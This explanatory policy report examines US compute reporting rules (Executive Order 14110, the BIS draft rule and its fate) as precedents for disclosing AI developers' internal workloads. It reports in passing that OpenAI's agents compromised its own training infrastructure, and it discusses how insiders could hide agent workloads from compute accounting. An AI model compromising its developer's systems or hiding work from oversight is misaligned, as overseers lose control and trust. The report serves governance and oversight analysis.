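# Government compute reporting rules as precedents for disclosing internal AI workloads

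## What are internal AI workloads, and why do compute reporting rules bear on them?

Compute is the computing work that chips do. It is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. From 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order used FLOP counts to decide which AI developers had to report to public authorities, and the EU's AI Act does so now. Both schemes centre on training new models. Developers also run many other jobs on their chips, some with models that nobody outside the company can access. An internal workload is any computing job that a developer runs for itself, such as an experiment, a test of a model's abilities or a group of AI agents writing code. Whether rules designed for training runs can serve as a precedent for disclosing internal workloads depends first on what those workloads are.

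### What a developer runs on its chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the parameters. At each step, the chips run the model forward on some data, measure the error in its output, and work backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Inference only runs the model forward, producing output without changing the parameters.

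Under a common rule of thumb, the forward pass takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and the backward pass takes four more. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, and producing T tokens with it takes about 2NT. Training a one-trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the US order required a report. Producing 50 trillion tokens with that model for its owner's staff takes about the same amount of compute, without a training run.

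Pre-training, the stage of training in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, has traditionally taken most of the compute. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are inference, so this stage involves both training and inference. Reinforcement learning also changed how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that techniques from around September 2024 let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training plus $20 million of pre-training matches what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training.

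Developers also use compute for work other than the main training run. They use models to write synthetic data for training other models, try ideas at small scale before risking a large run, train models that they never release, and evaluate models for skill and danger. Their staff use AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself with access to tools. Developers also run inference to serve customers. These jobs can be very numerous. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models, recounts a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs.

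Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models made up 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. That is a share of spending, and the final runs' share of the computation was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, showed that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

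### Models that only their makers can use

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model within its own operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies developing them, and that prediction has held up well. It also found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agent running time is roughly the right measure of how much computing goes to in-house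 agents, but it is a poor guide to useful output. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research will probably lag behind such metrics.

Some of that work used Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model, before it was available to customers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent, Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" during that period and said it had moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces his post, which also serves as advertising for Astra. Anthropic had a similar period with its model Mythos Preview. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

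The gap between the models AI companies have and the ones they sell may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These claims deserve some discount because the sources are anonymous and the argument is heated. But companies also have an incentive to hold models back. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that each release requires safeguards, legal work and extra training for skills that matter only to customers, all of which slows the developer's research. If the leading company expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than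 by selling today's model, it has less and less reason to release that model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that carries out privileged tasks, which are tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems on which models run. A publicly released model counts as internally deployed if it does this work. Earlier definitions covered only systems that nobody outside the company could use, so they left out a released model that rewrites its developer's training code. The wider definition is better for tracking how chips are used.

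### The worry about insiders

Suppose a company has a model stronger than any on the market and enough chips to run many thousands of copies. A few people decide who may use it and which jobs get chips. If they used it for their own purposes, the board might have no reason to notice, and the government might have no way to find out. A large secret project normally needs many employees, any of whom may refuse to take part or tell others. Using AI agents in place of employees weakens this check, and using a version of the model without its usual refusals removes most of it.

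Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the concern. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", pointing to their datacentres, models and unmatched expertise in using them. Charnock and colleagues list misuse by insiders among the risks of internal deployment. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve particular people. It also recommends that developers make their security hold even against senior executives and share information about how they are using their compute.

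A scheme of this kind might need very little compute by the company's standards. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One per cent of that, which could go unnoticed in a line marked "experiments", is about $1.1 million a day. At list prices, that would supply about 150 people using agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher. This comparison mixes two companies and ignores the margin in list prices, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

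The worry that insiders could run unauthorised workloads rests on opportunity, and no case has been documented. Large clusters also keep logs, and engineers notice when jobs they do not recognise take their chips. But the company owns the logs, and the insiders in question are the people best placed to explain away an odd entry. Unauthorised workloads can also arise without a human planning them. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its own agents had compromised it. A record of what the chips were doing, held by someone other than those running the jobs, would help in both situations.

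### Capacity, events and allocation

A compute reporting rule can require information about capacity, events or allocation. Capacity covers how many chips exist, how fast they are, where they are and who holds them. An event is a one-time occurrence that exceeds a threshold, such as a training run above a certain size. Allocation is what the chips were used for over a period, broken down by job or at least by category.

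A company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (close to the figure that Denain and Wu use for one Nvidia model), could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 30 per cent of peak speed. A capacity report gives the authorities that upper limit. If the company uses 10^26 operations on one training run, an event report covers that run but not the other 57 per cent of the quarter's capacity. If it trains twenty models at 10^25 operations each, no run reaches the US threshold. If it uses the whole cluster to run in-house agents, there may be no event to report.

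The US order called for reports on computing capacity (large clusters) and events (large training runs). The EU Act also relies on events, imposing duties when a model crosses a threshold of training compute or a company places a model on the market. Disclosing internal workloads requires information about allocation, meaning how a company divides its compute among different uses.

An episode at OpenAI shows the difference between counting chips and knowing how they are used. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class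 work had been roughly a quarter of the total. Total use hardly changed, and the shift did not require any change in the number of chips. An outside body with a perfect inventory of OpenAI's hardware would not have detected this large move of computing away from the company's most dangerous model, nor would it detect a move in the other direction.

The same gap affects proposals to slow AI development. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days by Patel's account, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Such a rule governs how a developer allocates its compute, so a chip count would not be enough to enforce it.

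Allocation is also the hardest of the three to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that large training runs and other AI jobs all consist of basic arithmetic operations, so they are hard to tell apart from the chips alone. One remedy is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as measuring all the compute a party used and checking that its declared uses add up to nearly the same total. If little compute is unaccounted for, the party did not have enough left for a large undeclared job.

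Both works address treaties between states, where the feared violation is usually a giant training run. The method is strong against such runs but weaker against insiders. If the company in the example above accounts for 95 per cent of its compute for the quarter, the missing 5 per cent is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far too few for a secret training run of 10^26. Yet a trillion-parameter model could use them to produce nearly six trillion tokens of secret agent work, or somewhat fewer because inference tends to use chips less efficiently. Checking that the totals add up is therefore not enough here. Someone also has to know what the declared jobs were for and whether the company labelled them honestly.

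Charnock and colleagues more modestly suggest that developers disclose, among other things, the share of their internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication and counted in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. Developers would also disclose which kinds of task the models do and roughly how many employees have access. The share alone would show a company shifting its computing towards internal use, but would not expose the misuse of one per cent of it. Charnock and colleagues concede that revealing such a shift might alarm competitors into doing the same.

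### Four tests for a reporting rule

Whatever kind of fact a reporting rule covers, how useful the rule is depends on what triggers a report, what the report contains, who receives it, and what happens if it is missing or false.

The trigger determines which activities are visible. A trigger tied to a product's release misses whatever the company never releases, while a calendar date catches ongoing work but may produce many reports in which nothing has changed. Content covers capacity, events and allocation, along with the unit of measurement, which matters because a job that uses its chips inefficiently looks small in FLOP and large in chip-hours. The recipient matters because of insiders. A report that goes no further than the chief executive offers no protection against the chief executive, and a regulator that receives one needs staff who can understand it. Consequences include the chance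 that someone will discover a violation, as well as the size of the fine.

Two disclosures already mentioned differ in detail, audience and legal force. OpenAI chose to publish unusually detailed allocation data for the public. No reporting duty obliged it to do so again, though the company says it will and argues that the law should require developers to track their progress publicly. Anthropic disclosed its figures because it wanted to sell shares. They show only how dollars were divided between research and customers, and they were meant for investors, who have no particular interest in what an agent did on a given night. But US securities law makes a company liable for material falsehoods in such a filing.

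## What did the 2023 US order make companies report?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The reporting duties take up little more than a page of the order, in section 4.2. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster, meaning many AI chips linked by a fast network so they can work on one job. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness for defence.

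### The duties in section 4.2

Companies had to report on their models if they were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities. The definition did not mention release, so a model that the company never released could also count.

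Such a company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned work on training and developing models, including how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model.

Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its required guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

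The rule for computing clusters was much simpler. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. They did not have to report what they used it for.

Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions for both duties. In the meantime, the order set these thresholds:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
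- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- a cluster in a single datacentre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, whose machines are "transitively connected" at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

Machines are "transitively connected" if a chain of fast links joins them. If machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the cluster.

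The network condition suits training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results. It suits in-house agents less well, because many copies of a model can run side by side with little communication. A company could therefore run an enormous number of agents on machines with slower links, and that hardware would not have met the definition.

### The thresholds in chips and days

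At peak speed, a cluster performing 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. No real training run sustains peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of peak, the run takes about 29 days. The order's cluster threshold therefore covered hardware that could train a reportable model in about a month.

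A developer could also train a reportable model on a cluster too slow to require reporting, given enough time. At a quarter of the threshold speed and the same 40 per cent utilization, the run would take about 116 days, which is long but feasible.

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. The number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on how the owner reads the datasheet. Nvidia lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but an asterisk marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed halves, according to an earlier datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary training does not use the feature, so the realistic peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and reaching the threshold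 takes about 101,000 chips.

The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which take less work to multiply. At that speed, about 51,000 chips reach the threshold, or about 25,000 with sparsity. The order did not specify a number format or mention sparsity, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could plausibly have argued that the cluster was well below the threshold, while a stricter reader would have put it above.

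For the model threshold, however, the 6ND rule of thumb gives the same operation count for any number format, and the order counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Switching to 8-bit training can therefore roughly halve a run's time without changing its reported size.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and a modest organisation could easily reach it. A thousand H100s running in BF16 at 40 per cent of peak throughput would cross it in about three days.

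### From a survey to a draft rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that regularly surveys industries important to defence, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building or planning to build dual-use foundation models.

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, had made the survey sound broader. She said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" (quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*). On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that companies now had to share vital information, especially safety test results. Months later, the law firm Mayer Brown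 (2024) concluded that this statement apparently referred to the survey, which BIS was by then calling a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

The answers were confidential, but the software trade association SIIA (2024) later asked BIS to refine the questions, which gives some idea of what they covered. SIIA wanted companies to have more room to explain whether they would "pause" development and what outside evaluators do, and it warned that the survey's general performance benchmarks would go out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a defence of using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, found that no model had officially been reported above 10^26 operations as of July 2024, so the survey must have dealt mostly with plans and with models below that threshold.

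BIS then proposed to make the survey a standing requirement. It published the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and allowed a month for comments. BIS said it wanted to learn whether American companies were producing models that the defence industry could use, and whether those models were reliable and safe from theft. It also wanted to know about dangerous abilities that adversaries might exploit.

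Under the draft procedure, the first step was for a company to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had any "applicable activities", meaning a training run of more than 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a large cluster. The notice had to include anything planned for the next six months, so the April notice would cover plans up to 15 October. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) notes that intending to carry out such an activity was enough to require a notice.

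This first notice could be fairly general, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). BIS would then send questions to get the details, and the company would have 30 days to answer all of them. If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, as many times as necessary. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time.

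A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this by email each quarter. After seven such quarters in a row, it could stop until it had an applicable activity again.

The look-ahead would work well for runs that a company plans far in advance, but badly for runs it decides on suddenly. Suppose a company files its April notice and decides on 20 April to start a run of just over 10^26 operations on 1 May, using a cluster at the threshold speed. The run ends around 30 May. The next notice is due on 15 July, more than six weeks later, and the answers to BIS's questions might not arrive until mid-August.

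The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed closing this gap by requiring an extra report within about a week of any unplanned run above the threshold. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* made a similar request because quarterly notices might miss rapid breakthroughs.

The draft also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded some slower clusters, and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one datacentre, which would have added clusters spread over several sites. It excluded sparsity from the calculation, which removes the most extreme reading of the H100 datasheet, but it still did not name a number format. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format anyone can train in, which gives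 the lower count of about 51,000 chips, though a final rule would have needed to specify the format.

A less obvious change affected clusters that a company already had. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but the operative text of the draft covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Under a literal reading, a company could report a new cluster once, send seven quarterly emails saying it had nothing to report, and then stop reporting while the cluster ran at full capacity. The draft's introduction, however, describes companies that "possess" clusters as covered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked BIS to clarify whether owners had to keep reporting the same cluster. So did SIIA and another technology trade association, CCIA (2024), which suggested a short confirmation that the cluster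 was still in operation. The answer would have determined whether BIS held a current inventory of computing capacity or only a record of purchases.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or about two months of one person's work.

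All three trade groups called this estimate far too low. The Chamber said each report would need people from infrastructure, modelling, evaluation, forecasting and legal teams. They are probably right, but even at ten times the estimated hours, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, while leading developers now spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reasonably described the cost as minimal compared with that of training large models.

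The change the trade groups wanted would also have seriously weakened the reporting. They asked for annual reports, or in the case of SIIA and CCIA, at least half-yearly ones. If companies filed annually and still looked only six months ahead, a company could decide on a training run just after filing and finish it nearly eleven months before BIS heard about it.

### What counted as training

The draft defined training, or a training run, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples, and counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as a kind of fine-tuning. Including fine-tuning was sensible because much of a model's ability now comes from the stages after pre-training.

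Evaluations and ordinary inference, including the work of in-house agents, fall outside the definition because a model that is only producing output does not learn. Small experiments do involve learning, but each would have been a separate run, far below the threshold.

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, but they would probably have counted because they are part of how it learns. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data would have counted. If one model writes text that a developer later uses to train another, neither model learns anything during the writing, so the developer would have had a decent argument for leaving that compute out.

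The draft also applied the threshold to a single training run, whereas the order had applied it to all the compute used to train a model. For example, a model might receive 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and, some months later, 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, but it exceeds the draft's only if the two stages count as one run, which the draft did not settle. Companies would therefore have had a reason to divide training into stages to avoid reporting.

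CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities companies would not have to report. Such a list would also have helped people who wanted more disclosure, because it would have shown which internal workloads the government had decided not to look at.

The draft applied to US companies and their foreign branches. Steptoe noticed that it did not mention subsidiaries, which suggests that a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary might not have had to report its training runs.

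### The questions BIS could ask

The thresholds determined only who had to file a notice. Most of the information would have come from BIS's follow-up questions, which the draft gave it wide freedom to choose. The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics. Three repeat the order's list of training activities, weights and red-team results. The fourth is other information about the safety and reliability of models, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The draft presents the fourth topic as one the order required, but BIS added it, since section 4.2 of the order contains no such item.

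Under that wording, BIS could have asked how a company divided its compute, and MIRI urged it to. In its comment, MIRI proposed that BIS ask for the share of each cluster used for training and for inference, an estimate of the share used for work other than AI, and details of how companies were using AI models to speed up their own research. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask which staff could access the hardware, how long the company kept its activity logs, and what systems it had for detecting unauthorised use. It proposed adding a fifth topic to cover the use of clusters explicitly, because none of the existing four mentioned clusters.

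MIRI's list is close to what a regulator would need to notice insiders misusing a company's chips, and MIRI wrote it in October 2024, when in-house agents were far less capable than they are now. The draft did not oblige BIS to adopt it. An agency that can choose its questions can keep up with the technology without rewriting its rules. But a less interested agency can ask very little, and if the questions and answers are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

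BIS's power to ask questions had two other limits. It could question only companies that had sent a notice, so a developer with no recent large training run and no new cluster might never be questioned. Steptoe also observes that the rule would have let BIS collect information but not order a company to change anything.

### Objections to counting operations

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with a lot of it may be harmless while a better-designed model trained with less may be dangerous. The Center wanted BIS to base its thresholds on model performance, in line with draft government guidelines that assess risk by what a model can do.

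Supporters of the rule conceded much of this. In its comment, MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take only about 4 × 10^24 today. MIRI also noted that fine-tuning can add dangerous skills for little extra compute, and that a model can become more capable without further training by using more compute at inference. It still considered training compute the best measure available. The advocacy group Encode agreed that it was likely the best proxy for now, but wanted BIS to modify or replace it as soon as possible. The order already required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

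A better reply to the objection is that a developer knows how much compute it plans to use before a run starts, but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. A performance threshold therefore cannot trigger a report on planned training. Once compute had triggered a report, the order also required the company to report on performance, through red-team results. The objection therefore applies most to models that fall below the compute threshold and are never reported, and less to the use of compute to decide which companies must report.

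For internal workloads, though, MIRI's point about inference is the serious one, since the order's model threshold leaves inference out.

SIIA and CCIA accepted the use of compute but worried that companies would count it differently. Both recommended counting principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. BIS had addressed one source of confusion in a note to the draft, specifying that each multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. AI chips mostly perform these steps, which multiply two numbers and add a third. A company counting each step as one operation would have recorded a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 6 × 10^25 and seen no need to report it.

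The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, where it may be unclear who owns a model. This seems a minor problem at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because an informal group of volunteers does not have access to 100,000 H100s for a month, and BIS expected the rule to affect only large companies.

Concerns about secrecy are harder to dismiss. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that compute information held by a regulator may become a prime target for espionage. The Defense Production Act protects survey answers from publication in most circumstances, but this protection does not stop hackers, and BIS was proposing to collect notices by email. SIIA objected in particular to emailing an encrypted attachment and then its password separately, since anyone with access to the mailbox would have both. The Center for AI Policy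 suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. MIRI proposed tiers of confidentiality, with the strictest protection for algorithmic secrets. These fixes are practical, and any agency collecting data on internal workloads would need them even more.

The draft also did not include a way to check what companies reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody had tested its accuracy against companies that might try to cheat. Even that credit is a little generous, because BIS completed only one survey of a small number of companies, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the quarterly system came into force.

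In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) proposed several ways to check the reports. Chipmakers would report large sales and datacentres would report their chips, so that BIS could compare these figures with the developers' reports. Later, mechanisms built into the chips could confirm where they were and how their owners were using them. Sales records would help BIS find undeclared clusters, but would not show what jobs were running on a declared one.

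Chaudhry's proposal for a confidential channel from employees to BIS is more useful against insiders. Under the draft rule, everything BIS learned about a company's work would have come through the company, so an engineer who noticed a job that did not match the official report would have had no way to tell BIS. IAPS recommended a similar channel for staff and third parties. Such a channel helps only if someone outside the inner circle sees the job, which becomes less likely as AI agents take over more of the work.

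## Why did the US reporting end, and what replaced it?

The reporting ended because it rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on the day he took office. The law behind that order is still in force and lets the government demand reports from industry. In June 2026 Trump instead set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government before release, but it does not measure compute.

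### The power to demand reports

Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that an executive order has the force of law, which it needs to impose duties on private companies, only if the president's power to issue it comes from the Constitution or from Congress. Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone, as necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. This expressly includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

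BIS was already using section 705 for industry surveys. Most of them ask about things like employment, supply chains, production, research and investment, and they usually begin with a request from the Defense Department, NASA or another agency. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under the general clearance it already held for these surveys. (Nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks such a clearance.)

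BIS still had to explain how AI safety tests relate to defence supply. In the draft rule in the Federal Register, it noted that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. It argued that more powerful models would improve those products, so the government needed to know which companies could build them. BIS also wanted to know how developers test their models, because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, and how they secure them, because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or tamper with. Since adversaries might also use the models, BIS wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that the government could decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter them.

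Most of this is what any large buyer would want to know about a supplier. The last step is harder to justify. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or copy itself onto other machines, matters a great deal for public safety but has little bearing on whether American industry can equip the armed forces. A sceptic could also object that a quarterly reporting duty with no end date is not a "study". BIS answered that it needed an ongoing assessment to keep its information up to date.

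The best defence of BIS is the Act's very broad definition of "national defense". It includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and, through a cross-reference to disaster law, preparations to reduce the effects of a hazard on civilians. A model that can find and exploit software flaws plainly bears on critical infrastructure, and one that helps someone make a biological weapon is arguably a hazard. Morrison Foerster quoted these definitions soon after Biden signed the order and left open whether they covered the new reports.

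Supporters could add that presidents have long used the Act loosely, but those uses are weak precedents for AI reporting. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, counts hundreds of uses, some not directly related to defence. Some members of Congress objected when Biden used the Act to expand clean energy production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Trump has since used it for natural gas. These uses involved paying companies to produce more, and the Act's definition mentions energy production by name.

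Later events have helped BIS's case more than precedent has. In 2024 BIS had to predict that defence would come to depend on commercial models, which is now government policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump issued a memorandum in June 2026 on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

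The legal basis for requiring reports on internal workloads may be stronger than it was for safety tests. BIS routinely asks manufacturers about production and research, and asking how a company divides its computing between training, research and serving customers is similar. If section 705 covered any of the AI reporting, it probably covered that question.

Litigation was unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Courts generally review an agency's action only once it is final, and the rule was still a draft. A company would have had to challenge the January 2024 survey instead, and it had much less reason to sue once Trump revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service's account of the order's end mentions the revocation but no court ruling.

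### Revocation, and what it left in place

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked Biden's AI order after 448 days. The new White House had called the previous administration's AI regulation "onerous" and described worries about safety as "hand-wringing", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). These complaints are about AI regulation in general, not the burden of requiring a few very rich companies to send a quarterly email.

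Comments on the BIS rule closed on 11 October 2024, leaving BIS 101 days to finish the rule before the change of government. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal that November. Formally withdrawing it would make little practical difference, because a proposed rule is not legally binding.

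The revocation ended the instruction for BIS to collect reports but left its power to do so. Section 705 and the delegation to Commerce both remained, so BIS could have sent AI developers another survey the next day without a new law or order. But an administration that thought the reports onerous had no reason to use that power.

After the order was revoked, the answers companies had already given stayed confidential under section 705, which forbids publishing them unless the President decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out what BIS did with the answers afterwards.

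Then the Act itself lapsed. Under its sunset clause, most of its powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* records that most of them ended on 30 September 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them. So the government lost the power to demand new reports until Congress revived the Act in November.

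Congress has since renewed the Defense Production Act for only a few months at a time. The November law kept it going until 30 January 2026. The annual defence act then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress moved the date again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September. Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48. Those votes were mainly about funding the government, and the extension takes up only one sentence of the law.

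None of this reflects hostility to the Act, which Congress supports but sometimes lets expire. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money going to a pipeline that would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and notes an earlier lapse from October 1990 to August 1991.

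The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August it had no counterpart in the Senate. An amendment filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have attached the bill to the annual defence bill. H.R. 7688 would also require a declared emergency before the government could put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, a power that belongs to a different part of the Act from section 705.

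### The voluntary review of 2026

The White House's attitude changed when models became very good at hacking. After Anthropic showed Mythos to a limited group of companies and researchers in April 2026, officials began meeting with the industry. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but held back out of concern that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a similar one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

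Under the order, national security and civilian agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release, and select operators of critical infrastructure can also get access before the public does. The Congressional Research Service says the 30 days come before the model goes to these "trusted partners", while Crowell & Moring says they come before public release. On either reading, a plan to release the model starts the process.

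The order explicitly says that it creates no requirement for a licence or permit. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule.

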